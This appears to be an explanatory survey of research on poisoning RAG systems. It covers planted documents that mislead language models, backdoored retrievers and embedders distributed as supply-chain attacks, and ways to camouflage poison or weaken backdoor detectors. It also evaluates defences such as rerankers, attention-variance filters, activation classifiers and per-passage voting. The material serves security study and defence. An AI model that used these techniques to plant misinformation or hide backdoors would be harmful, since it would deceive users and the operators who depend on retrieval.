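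*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds documents that invent events that supposedly changed the answer to a question, and institutions claimed to endorse the new answer. Four open models with four to eight billion parameters gave the false answer to 86% to 91% of the questions sampled from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of those from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of those from MS MARCO.

The highest of these figures comes from a tiny corpus. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 passages marked as relevant to their test questions, then added 100 planted documents. These made up about 45% of the index and took 47% of the top-five places, roughly what a random draw would give. The test gives evidence of how small models react to planted documents, but not of whether a retriever would find them among millions of others.

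Retrieval was somewhat harder on MS MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages. At least one planted document reached the top five for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded for 61% to 63%, so the models seem to have adopted the false answer almost every time they received it. At least one of PoisonedRAG's single texts reached the top five for 88% of questions, but that attack succeeded for only 34% to 43%. These retrieval counts include documents planted for other questions, which makes the comparison less precise, but the gap is wide.

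The smaller gaps between the attacks deserve little weight. ToxicRAG led the best rival by 0 to 11 percentage points, but its own score with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions differed by 17 points between two tests with the same stated settings (88% in the main test and 71% in the second).

### Results with newer language models

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five single-document attacks on eight language models. They kept only questions the system answered correctly without an attack, which avoids the problem with PoisonedRAG's sample. The table gives success rates averaged over the three question sets. The smaller models are Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini.

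| What the planted text does | Four smaller models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG, one text) | 55% | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| Cites invented experts (AuthChain) | 74% | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| Pushes the false answer directly (PIA-direct) | 78% | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |
| Calls the true answer outdated (CorruptRAG) | 77% | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
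| Calls the true answer a mistake (DenialRAG) | 84% | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |

Newer models are not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 gave the false answer more often than the older GPT-4o under every attack. GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, resisted most of them better than GPT-5.2 did, but CorruptRAG still succeeded against it 79% of the time.

Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a claimed update is harder for a model to reject than a claimed mistake. A model can check a statement about the past against what it learned in training, but it can't rule out that something has changed since then. Operators want a RAG system to prefer newer documents to the model's old knowledge, and CorruptRAG exploits that behaviour. A model that stopped deferring to retrieved text would resist the attack but also ignore genuine updates.

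The rates may be too high for the stronger models because the researchers, like Zou and colleagues, counted responses that mentioned the false answer only to reject it as successes. They also didn't report retrieval rates, so it's unclear how many attacks failed because the text was never retrieved and how many failed even though the model received it.

Success rates for the same attack can also differ widely between studies. Against GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the version of CorruptRAG in this comparison succeeded for 85% of questions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and for 44% in those by Zhurekbay and colleagues. The second study's stricter choice of questions explains only part of the gap. If the first system had already failed on 30% of its questions, as PoisonedRAG's did, and the attack succeeded on all of those, it would still have succeeded on 79% of the others (55 out of 70).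 The rest of the gap must come from other differences, which could include the wording of the planted texts, the version of Contriever or changes to GPT-4o. A success rate measured on one system therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another, even one with the same language model.

### Camouflaged documents

A planted document that contains the question is easy to find, because a program can compare each retrieved passage with the question. Several documents planted for the same question also have embeddings that form a tight group, which some filters look for. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids both signs. It leaves out the question, mixes true material with the false claim, and changes some of the words so that the embeddings of the ten documents planted for each question lie further apart.

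Averaged across seven defences, the attack succeeded for 61.8% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. PoisonedRAG, also with ten texts per question, succeeded for 44.8% and 42.6%. The sample was 1,000 questions from each dataset, ten times the usual size. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time in a check of its verdicts.

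CamoDocs' advantage didn't extend to the other question sets. With three open models, CamoDocs averaged 61% to 63% on HotpotQA but only 32% to 35% on Natural Questions and 25% to 26% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG averaged 42% to 46% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO under the same defences.

Retrieval is probably the reason, because HotpotQA is the dataset on which PoisonedRAG's false claims could reach the top five without the question. When Jung and colleagues put the question back into their documents, the averages rose to between 43% and 50% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but a simple search for the question's wording then caught most of the attacks. Including the question makes a document easier to retrieve but also easier to detect, and how much an attacker loses by leaving it out depends on the corpus.

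The documents are harder for programs to detect than for people. Even after a step that made them more readable, the published sample contains stray words unrelated to its subject, which someone who opened the document would probably notice.

### From one retriever to another

PoisonedRAG's black-box texts aren't tuned to a particular retriever, and they worked about equally well with all three that Zou and colleagues tested. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with Contriever, 96% with a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, and 95% with ANCE. Any retriever that rates a question as similar to itself is exposed to this method, so an operator gains little by keeping the choice of retriever secret.

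Attacks that tune a text to a particular model's weights transfer less easily to other models. Jung and colleagues tuned their documents on ANCE and then attacked systems with other embedders. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, average success across the seven defences was 60.8% with Contriever, 51.2% with the smallest Qwen3 embedder, and 41.0% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial model from 2022 whose weights are not public. To test the OpenAI model, they paid to embed the whole corpus of more than five million passages.

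The attack loses a third of its strength between the first and the last but still works. But the documents are tuned mainly to avoid filters and reach the top-k largely because they are about the right subject, so the result is weak evidence that text tuned purely for retrieval would carry over as well.

Other attacks also tune the text for the language model. Zou and colleagues adapted an existing method of searching for strings that make a language model produce a chosen response. No retriever returned the strings, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time on Natural Questions. By contrast, the retriever did return the strings in the attack by Zhong and colleagues, but they did not affect the language model's response.

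Joint-GCG, an attack published in 2026, tunes a text against the retriever and the language model together. Zhurekbay and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it assumes a stronger attacker with access to the models' internals. That assumption is realistic for a system built entirely from published models. If the system's language model is closed, the attacker would have to tune the text on a substitute model.

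### Documents that block an answer

An attacker may want the system to give no answer rather than a false one. For example, a company might want an assistant to say that it has no information about a product recall. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024). They plant "blocker" documents that make the system decline to answer a question it could have answered from its corpus.

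A blocking attack doesn't show up in the usual attack success rate, which counts only responses that contain the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG's simplest baseline, which planted only copies of the question, may well have been a blocking attack. Zou and colleagues had told the model that if the passages lacked the answer, it should say it didn't know. Many of the responses without the false answer were therefore probably refusals, which they did not count.

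A refusal also attracts less suspicion than a false statement. Users can't easily tell it from a refusal caused by an ordinary gap in the corpus, and it contains no false claim to check.

### What raises or lowers success

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) counted refusals and tested all 432 combinations of seven settings, including the question set, the retriever, the number of passages retrieved and the language model. Their questions were 100 pairs with similar meaning, taken from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They then used regression to estimate the average effect of each setting.

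The table gives some of these effects in percentage points. The first two rows compare retrievers with BM25. The graph-based retriever follows links between related documents instead of relying on similarity alone. The last row compares OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

| Change | Planted text in the top-k | False answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
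| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 | +9.8 | −2.5 |
| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | none | +16.9 | −8.8 | −8.0 |

The graph-based retriever offered the most protection, but more than half of the false answers it prevented became refusals rather than correct answers. The dense retriever returned planted texts nearly as often as BM25 did, yet the system answered correctly more often with the dense retriever, probably because it also found better genuine passages, which gave the model evidence to weigh against the planted text.

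The comparison depends partly on the attack. The planted passages repeated the wording of the question, which helps them rank highly in a keyword search such as BM25, so BM25 might do better against passages that avoid that wording. The differences between retrievers also depended on the questions. The dense and graph-based retrievers clearly reduced exposure on MS MARCO, but on HotpotQA planted passages reached the top-k almost every time at the larger values of *k*, whichever retriever the system used.

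The choice of language model had the largest effect on the share of false answers, although it does not affect what the retriever returns. Llama 4 Scout refused more often and repeated the planted claim less often. Testing only the retriever would miss this difference.

Retrieving five passages instead of two gave the model a planted text 9.2 percentage points more often, but it also added genuine passages, and the share of false answers changed by less than 4.4 points. Adding a clean second copy of the corpus lowered the share of false answers by 4.4 points. Planting the texts in that copy as well raised it by 6.2 points, which more than cancelled the benefit. Passage size and overlap had no consistent effect within the narrow ranges tested.

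### Influence spread over several mild documents

A related attack uses planted texts that are individually weaker and relies on their combined effect. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, plant five documents per question, each of which is about four-fifths ordinary text. One document may only make the false answer seem plausible, while another presents it as accepted background. They tested this attack in 108 combinations of settings, with the same retrievers, language models and question pairs as the factor study.

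The number of passages retrieved mattered more here. Retrieving five instead of two exposed the model to a planted text 14.1 points more often and raised the share of false answers by 7.6 points. The attack works best when several of its documents are retrieved together, which is more likely with a longer list. This qualifies the common advice to retrieve more passages so that genuine ones outnumber planted ones. PoisonedRAG succeeds less often once the system retrieves more passages than the attacker has planted. But if the attacker has planted at least as many texts as the system retrieves, a longer list can include more of them.

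The graph-based retriever lowered the share of false answers by 6.4 points under this attack, compared with 14.3 points under the more direct one. Planting the documents in both copies of the corpus had the largest effect, raising the share of false answers by 11 points.

Pereira and colleagues also report that these documents look far less suspicious than those of the direct attack. They measured this with their own scoring rule, which gives a sentence up to 80 of 100 points for stating the false answer in the question's terms. Documents designed to rarely state that answer will score low almost by definition. The researchers would need human reviewers or independently built filters to show that the documents are hard to detect.

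## Experiments with a tampered retriever

An attacker who alters the retriever controls the ranking in which a planted document would otherwise have to compete, and may not need access to the victim's computers. They can publish an altered embedder on a model-sharing site, perhaps as an improved version of a popular one, and wait for organisations to download it. Or they can publish a set of training pairs that creates a backdoor when an organisation fine-tunes its embedder on them (trains it further). Security researchers call these supply-chain attacks because the victim installs the harmful component.

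The language model can also carry a backdoor. In *RAGLeak*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), an altered language model leaks the private documents that an untampered retriever gives it. When the retriever has the backdoor instead, the language model works normally but receives the wrong texts.

### How ordinary retrieval can stay almost unchanged

A backdoor responds to a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a topic or one particular question. In the parental-leave example, the question has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the passage about the canteen scores 0.00. An altered embedder could give this one question the vector (0.6, −0.8) and leave every other vector unchanged, so a question about sick pay would get the same results as before. For the parental-leave question, the canteen passage would now score 1.00, the passage with the answer 0.60, and the one that repeats the question −0.28.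 If *k* is 1, the language model would receive only the canteen passage.

Accuracy tests rarely reveal this because they average over many questions, few of which contain the trigger. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), only eight of 1,000 sampled trivia questions naturally contained the trigger. A retriever that failed on all eight would lower accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, about as much as accuracy might differ between two untampered versions of a model.

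### Poisoned training pairs

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) built an early backdoored dense retriever that reacts to grammatical mistakes. They altered a fifth of the training pairs and planted 10,000 passages among 21 million from Wikipedia. On correctly written questions from Natural Questions, the retriever found an answer in its top five results 67.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a normally trained retriever, and it returned a planted passage for only 0.5% of questions. When the questions contained mistakes, it returned a planted passage for 18.9% of them. On the other four question sets, that rate ranged from 8.8% to 52.2%.

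These rates count any planted passage in the top five, whatever it contains, so they don't show how many answers would change. The rate also depended on how the victim trained the retriever. On one question set, it was 3.5% without hard negatives, 12.5% with a mix of hard and other negatives, and 59.9% with hard negatives alone. Developers use hard negatives to improve accuracy, but they also strengthened the backdoor. Training with hard negatives alone made the backdoor easier to notice, though, because the retriever returned planted passages for 14.5% of correctly written questions.

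In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) used a whole topic as the trigger. Their planted document contains an instruction for the language model, such as recommending a link or advertising a delivery service. The victim fine-tunes an embedder on pairs that connect questions about the topic with this document. For comparison, Clop and Teglia also planted a small set of documents about the topic and left the retriever unchanged. The table shows how often a planted document ranked first.

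| Topic and corpus | Planted documents, normal retriever | One planted document, backdoored retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 3,633 medical documents | 63% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease, HotpotQA (over 5 million passages) | 17% | 99% |
| Nutrition, medical documents | 14% | 97% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6% | 98% |

The backdoor helped the attack most on nutrition, a broad topic with no single keyword for a planted document to match. Accuracy tests alone would not have revealed the backdoor. On the medical documents, the top result for ordinary questions was relevant 48% of the time before fine-tuning, 52% after fine-tuning on clean pairs, and 51% or 52% after fine-tuning on poisoned pairs. Clop and Teglia acknowledge that the attack is harder to set up than corpus poisoning, because the victim has to train on the attacker's data.

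In *TrojanRAG*, by Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), the attacker publishes a retriever and a knowledge base that contains false texts. Some triggers are rare letter combinations that the attacker types, and others are everyday phrases that users might type by accident. On Natural Questions, the language model Vicuna gave exactly the attacker's answer to 90% of questions with a rare letter combination and 89% of questions with an everyday phrase, compared with 5% in a clean system. On questions without a trigger, the change in the share of exactly correct answers ranged from a drop of 6.2 percentage points to a gain of 2.1 across four language models.

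Those four models had about seven billion parameters and belong to an older generation. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) later tested TrojanRAG with GPT-4o mini, instructing the model to check what it read. TrojanRAG's retriever returned the false passages every time, but the attack succeeded for only 41% or 42% of questions. PoisonedRAG, which does not alter the retriever, reached 39% and 48% in its two versions under similar conditions. When the language model checks its sources, an attacker gains little from a backdoor that only ranks false passages higher. The tampering also made the retriever much worse on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which would help an operator recognise it.

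### Altering the retriever for single questions

Dai and colleagues designed an attack to overcome this checking. The attacker alters the retriever so that, for a target question, it also returns a text that discourages the language model from doubting the false passages. The attacker still has to get that text and the false passages into the corpus.

With Contriever as the retriever, the attack succeeded for 69% to 95% of questions across six language models and three question sets. Attacks that only planted documents succeeded for at most 59%. A response that also gave the correct answer didn't count as a success, which is a stricter criterion than in most earlier work.

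In the main test, however, the researchers altered the retriever separately for each of 100 questions. An attacker who publishes a single model would probably want it to cover several targets, and each additional target makes the attack weaker and easier to notice. The next table shows both effects. Normal retrieval is measured by nDCG at 100, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question set | nDCG before | Change with 1, 5 and 25 targets | Attack success with 1, 5 and 25 targets |
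|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 33.3 | −0.2, −0.5, −1.4 | 94%, 90%, 78% |
| HotpotQA | 52.9 | −0.3, −2.2, −4.6 | 84%, 83%, 78% |
| MS MARCO | 26.9 | −0.4, −0.6, −2.6 | 87%, 86%, 83% |

With one target, the largest drop on any of 13 BEIR datasets was 1.5 points. With 25 targets, the drop on HotpotQA was large enough for someone to notice by comparing the model with the original. The drop also depends on the embedder. On Natural Questions, SimCSE lost 0.2 points and GTE lost 2.6.

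In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered two embedders in current use, BGE-M3 and the smallest Qwen3 model. They targeted 100 questions per dataset and planted five passages for each question. Altering the embedders raised the average number of planted passages in the top five results from 2.65 to 4.93 for Natural Questions, from 1.87 to 4.84 for MS MARCO and from 4.72 to 5.00 for HotpotQA. The researchers report that results for other questions stayed largely the same.

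Even with the original retrievers, planted passages took an average of 53%, 37% and 94% of the top five places, close to what Zou and colleagues measured for false claims planted without the question. With an altered retriever, the attacker can leave the question out and still fill the top five, so a filter that looks for copied questions would not detect the planted passages.

### Why cleaning the corpus does not help

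An operator could stop the attacks described so far by deleting every planted text, although the altered retriever would remain in place. Xu and colleagues designed attacks that need no planted text. They tested two altered embedders on agents that search an unchanged corpus repeatedly, using 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

One backdoor made the retriever return barely relevant passages whenever the question contained a trigger, such as the word "author". The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the trigger, scores with the altered retrievers were within 1.9 points of scores with the originals. Inserting the trigger lowered scores by 19 to 31 points.

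An inserted word might confuse a system even without a backdoor, so the researchers also ran 90 questions that already contained "author" through the original and altered retrievers. The altered ones scored 14 to 35 points lower, which shows that the backdoor causes most of the damage.

Another backdoor promoted a document already in the corpus, an article about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of questions with the trigger, the article appeared in the top three in every round of searching, however the agent reworded its query. But it also appeared for about 2% to 3% of questions without the trigger. With the original retrievers, it never appeared for those questions, so an operator reviewing the logs might notice how often it was being retrieved.

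A third backdoor made the agent keep searching. At its strongest setting, it increased the number of searches by 78% to 88% and the time per answer by 80% to 126%, while the answers got worse. An attacker could use it to raise costs for a company that pays for each search and each token.

An attacker who tampers with the retriever but plants no texts can't introduce a claim that the corpus doesn't contain, but they can hide evidence or make the retriever favour an existing document. In a company's files, the favoured document could be an outdated policy or a positive review of one supplier. Every document would be genuine, so inspecting the corpus would reveal nothing wrong.

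### What safe file formats check

Older model files often use a Python format called pickle, which can run code while the file loads. An attacker can hide a program in such a file and take over the computer that opens it. The newer safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading it runs no code from the file.

A retriever backdoor consists of numbers in the model's weights. The safetensors format doesn't restrict their values, so a file containing an altered embedder is still valid. Similarly, a spreadsheet without macros can't install a virus, but its figures can still be wrong. Dai and colleagues make the same point about existing supply-chain safeguards, which mainly check for executable code. A checksum, which shows whether a file has changed, can expose a tampered copy of a known model. It doesn't help if the publisher altered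 the model in a new version, because there is no clean original to compare it with.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Dai and colleagues looked for traces of tampering in the weights of their own altered retriever. They compared statistical summaries of the altered layers with those of two clean versions of Contriever, assuming that the defender already knew which layers to examine. The summaries were nearly identical. Dai and colleagues also argue that a defender would find it very hard to reconstruct a trigger that is a single question, but they did not test this.

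Xu and colleagues had more success with methods that examine how a retriever responds to questions. They tried seven detectors on 1,000 questions, 30 of which contained the trigger, and measured how well each detector separated those 30 from the rest. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 50 (perfect separation), five of the seven scored between 38 and 47 on the backdoor that returns irrelevant passages. However, before publishing the model, an attacker can weaken the signals these detectors use. After this change, the same five scored between 15 and 29, and the backdoor still worked.

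Even the higher figures overstate what an operator could achieve, because the scale treats high and low scores for suspicious questions alike, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to look for. The detectors also work only if some of the questions they examine contain the trigger. A common trigger word like "author" will appear in any large log, but a trigger that is a single target question may not appear until it does harm.

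Organisations often fine-tune a downloaded embedder on their own data, but this didn't remove the backdoor in Xu and colleagues' tests. They fine-tuned an altered embedder on 27,500 clean examples for between 5 and 30 passes through the data. On HotpotQA, its F1 score on questions with the trigger was 25.6 before this training and 25.5 after five passes. Longer training brought no consistent improvement, and setting the smallest 30% of the weights to zero before the fine-tuning made no real difference. Another method, in which the defender adds a backdoor of their own and then trains it away, removed only the defender's backdoor.

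This evidence comes from one embedder and one trigger word. The clean examples may have resembled the data used to build the backdoor, in which case the model had little new to learn from them. Fine-tuning on very different texts might work better. Replacing the embedder certainly removes the backdoor, but the operator then has to recompute every passage vector, which can take hours for a large corpus.

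A separate, trusted reranker could move irrelevant passages back down the ranking, but in many systems the reranker is also a downloaded model. In a small test on 50 questions, Dai and colleagues altered a reranker so that its score for a chosen text rose from 0 to 0.999 on average, while its other scores hardly changed.

### How realistic is the threat?

Anyone can edit a wiki page, but an attacker with a tampered embedder needs an organisation to choose it over hundreds of others. This is the main obstacle, since most organisations will prefer an embedder from a well-known developer. The attacker also has to guess which questions people will ask, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

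Dai and colleagues argue that developers often trust unknown publishers. They counted more than 355 fine-tuned versions of BGE-M3 on Hugging Face, including a Korean version with about 85,000 downloads and a Spanish legal one with about 76,000. These figures suggest demand for specialised versions, but they aren't evidence of tampering. Download counts can also overstate use in working systems, since automated tests can fetch the same file many times. Still, a team that needs an embedder for Spanish legal text has few well-known suppliers.

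Xu and colleagues add that altering the retriever can be easier than altering the corpus when the corpus is closed to outsiders, as with a collection of official technical manuals. Attackers who run the system themselves don't need to persuade anyone else to use a tampered retriever. Liu and colleagues point out that a shopping platform could alter the retriever in its own assistant to promote certain products.

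If an altered embedder becomes popular, it reaches every system that uses it, whereas a planted document affects only systems that index it. Most of the attacks in these experiments also need planted texts, which limits this advantage. One altered model could mislead many assistants that search Wikipedia or the web, because they can all retrieve the same planted page. To mislead a thousand companies about their own policies, an attacker would have to plant a text in each company's files. Only backdoors that hide or promote existing documents avoid this requirement, and Xu and colleagues built theirs with knowledge of the corpus.

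All of these results come from laboratory systems. Dai and colleagues make the most detailed case that the threat is realistic, but they cite no altered retriever found in use. The nearest examples they cite involve other kinds of attack. The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that it had found malicious models on Hugging Face, but the danger was hidden code, which safe file formats are meant to stop. In 2023, the company Mithril Security uploaded a language model with altered weights to the same site to show that it could be done. The lack of a cited case is only weak evidence that attackers have left retrievers alone, because an operator who sees a wrong answer is likely to blame the documents or the language model first.

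## Tests of defences against poisoned documents

An operator can try to catch a planted document before the system indexes it, while the retriever ranks passages, or when the language model answers. Researchers usually test a defence by running a known attack with and without it. A lower attack success rate doesn't prove the defence is useful, though, because attacks would also never succeed against a system that refused every question.

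*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a thesis by He (2026), describes tests of an assistant that answers from UK government guidance on building regulations. The tests used 150 questions about specific values, such as the width of an escape stair. With five planted passages per question and no defence, 22% of the answers gave the false value in place of the right one. In one defence, a second model checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Every configuration with this check met the target for limiting attack success, but only by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. Accuracy on the clean corpus fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main test, the checker flagged answers only as unconfirmed, never as contradicted by their evidence.

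### Before retrieval

Screening new documents by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, takes little computation. It should catch the meaningless strings of the earliest attacks, but PoisonedRAG texts are harder to detect this way because each consists of an ordinary question and a fluent passage from a language model. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, a threshold that caught nearly all the planted texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. On Natural Questions, the texts from Yang and colleagues' own attack had an average perplexity of 55, against 32 for genuine passages, but the ranges overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

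Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large corpus. If an attacker planted 500 texts among the 2.7 million passages used for Natural Questions, a screen that caught all 500 but also flagged 1% of the genuine passages would produce about 27,000 false alarms, or more than 50 for every planted text.

Removing exact duplicates didn't help either, because a language model had written each planted passage separately and no two were identical. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with or without this step.

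An operator can also screen documents by origin instead of wording. One layer of the defence in He's thesis withheld every passage whose document was missing from a list of approved files. This kept planted passages out without measurably lowering accuracy on the clean corpus, although the result met the test's criterion by only 0.36 points, and a variant with a different setting lost 32 points. However, the filter didn't cover the descriptions in the graph of facts that the assistant builds from its documents. When a genuine amendment was missing from the approved list, its wording still reached the language model through the graph in 14 of 16 measurable cases, and planted text got through the same way. An origin check therefore has to happen before the program builds anything from a document. It suits a closed collection but not an assistant that searches the web, which has no list of approved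 pages to check against.

Some defences reword the question before searching. If a planted text contains the exact words "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", a search for "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" might miss it. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, GPT-4 reworded each question five times. Attack success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The effect was small because an embedder places questions with the same meaning close together. A rewording different enough to miss the planted text would probably miss the genuine answers too.

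### Filters on the retrieved passages

Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones only slowly. When a system retrieved 50 passages per HotpotQA question, PoisonedRAG's five planted texts made up about a tenth of what the language model received, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of questions.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that planted texts written for the same question tend to resemble one another. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and looks for a suspiciously tight group. Before removing a group, it checks how many words its passages share, because the group might contain one planted text and several genuine passages.

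A second stage handles whatever remains. The language model first generates information about the question without using the corpus. It then compares this with the retrieved passages, discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from the source it rates as more reliable.

The next table shows what each stage adds when PoisonedRAG plants one text per question. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the attack success rate, for the language model Mistral Nemo 12B.

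| System under attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42%, 51% | 28%, 68% | 52%, 43% |
| Group filter only | 46%, 40% | 38%, 54% | 50%, 44% |
| Both stages | 67%, 11% | 74%, 13% | 84%, 12% |

The group filter does little against a single planted text, which has no near-copies to form a group with. Nearly all the protection here comes from the second stage. Without an attack, the full system answered as many questions correctly as the undefended one.

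However, the second stage depends on what the language model learned in training. Mistral answered 70% of the Natural Questions sample correctly without documents, so the corpus may have contributed little to the 67% in the table. The retrieved passages did help on the other two sets, where the defended system's accuracy was 17 and 14 points higher than the model's alone. But all three sets contain questions about public facts, whereas organisations build RAG systems for questions such as how much parental leave a company offers. The model would have no knowledge of its own to compare with the passages on those questions.

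Hybrid retrieval, which merges a dense and a keyword ranking, could also filter out some poisoned documents. Meaningless strings tuned to one embedder share few words with the question, so they should rank low in the keyword search. PoisonedRAG's texts should still get through because they include the question, so hybrid retrieval would mainly hinder attackers who leave the question out to avoid detection. These predictions follow from how the two rankings work and still need testing against the attacks.

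### Rerankers

A reranker processes the question and a candidate passage together, so it should be better than the retriever at detecting passages that merely repeat the question. Yang and colleagues trained two small rerankers on 1,000 ordinary questions, with no attack examples. The retriever then fetched 100 candidates for each test question, and the reranker kept five. The table gives attack success rates for 500 questions from Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question and Llama 3 8B as the language model.

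| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| New attack, reranker unknown | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| New attack, tuned to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

The rerankers more than halved the success of the older attacks. They also raised accuracy when there was no attack, from 33.4% to 37.4% and 41.4%, which few other defences do.

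Before reranking, Yang and colleagues added the user's question to every candidate, which removed the advantage of planted texts that already contained it. Part of the protection comes from this step, which most systems lack, so an operator who installs a reranker without it shouldn't expect the same figures.

The new attack in the last two rows uses passages written in the style that rerankers tend to favour. It succeeded for almost two-thirds of questions even when the attacker knew nothing about the particular reranker. An attacker who had the reranker's weights could raise that to more than 70% by changing about 1% of the characters. Passages tuned to one reranker also worked against the other. Success on HotpotQA fell only from 72.8% to 65.8%, so keeping the choice of reranker secret gives limited protection.

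### Attention and activations

A language model gives each token in the prompt a weight, called attention, at every step of producing an answer. If one planted passage overrides nine genuine ones, the answer probably draws unusually heavily on that passage. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, built a filter on this idea. It adds up the attention each passage receives as the answer is produced, converts the totals to percentages and calculates their variance. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance no longer exceeds the threshold, or when it has removed as many passages as the operator thinks an attacker could have planted.

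If ten passages receive 10% each, the variance is zero. If one receives 37% and the others 7% each, the variance is 81, above the threshold of 26.2 that the researchers derived from clean search results. A single passage crosses the threshold at about 25% if the other nine share the rest equally.

The main tests used ten passages per question, one of them planted, and five language models. With the filter, average attack success was between 5% and 7% on each of three question sets, and accuracy without an attack fell by an average of 4% to 6%. GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, so the researchers ran the same passages through the open model Mistral 7B and used its attention instead. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, one version of the filter lowered PoisonedRAG's success against GPT-4o from 26.6% to 9.2%, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 69.8%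 to 63.0%.

The filter can also remove a genuine passage. If only one genuine passage contains the answer, the language model will draw on it heavily, which makes it look just like a planted one. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two genuine passages support the right answer and that planted passages are in the minority.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) classifies answers as correct or poisoned using a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt. It records the activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt. A small neural network, trained on correct and poisoned answers, then compares this recording with 100 labelled examples and gives the answer the label of the closest one. This takes about two milliseconds per answer.

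Across five language models and three question sets, the program caught between 97% and 99.9% of poisoned answers. It wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7% of correct ones, usually around 1%. Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common attacks are. If one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, 100,000 answers will include 100 poisoned ones. A detector that catches 98% of poisoned answers and flags 1% of correct ones would catch 98 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

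The training and test data contained correct answers and poisoned ones, but no ordinary mistakes, such as an answer taken from an outdated document. The results therefore don't show how the method would label such a mistake. The method also needs access to the language model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. The largest model in the tests had 13 billion parameters.

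### Answering from each passage separately

The filters above look for something unusual in a planted text or its effects, so a new kind of text may escape them. RobustRAG, a system presented by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, instead limits how much any planted text can affect the answer. The language model answers the question once for each passage, with only that passage in the prompt, and abstains if the passage has no relevant information. A program then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

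Suppose that, of ten genuine passages, seven lead to votes for the right answer, two to votes for a wrong answer and one to an abstention. An attacker then replaces some of those seven with texts that support the wrong answer.

| Passages replaced | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Two corrupted votes leave the right answer ahead by 5 to 4, and a third reverses the result. However persuasive a planted text is, it can change at most one vote, because it is in the prompt for only one of the ten answers.

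Xiang and colleagues turn this into a test that needs only the untouched passages. If *k*′ is the number of planted passages, *n*₁ the votes for the leading answer among the untouched passages, and *n*₂ the votes for the runner-up, the leading answer is certain to win when

$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

If two of the ten passages are planted, the other eight give the leading answer five votes and the runner-up two. Two planted votes can't close that gap, so the result is safe. If three are planted, the other seven split four to two, and three planted votes could change the result.

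The example shows the worst case, in which every planted text displaces a passage that votes for the right answer. In practice, planted texts displace the lowest-ranked passages. If those were the two wrong votes and the abstention, the right answer would still win by 7 to 3 against three planted texts.

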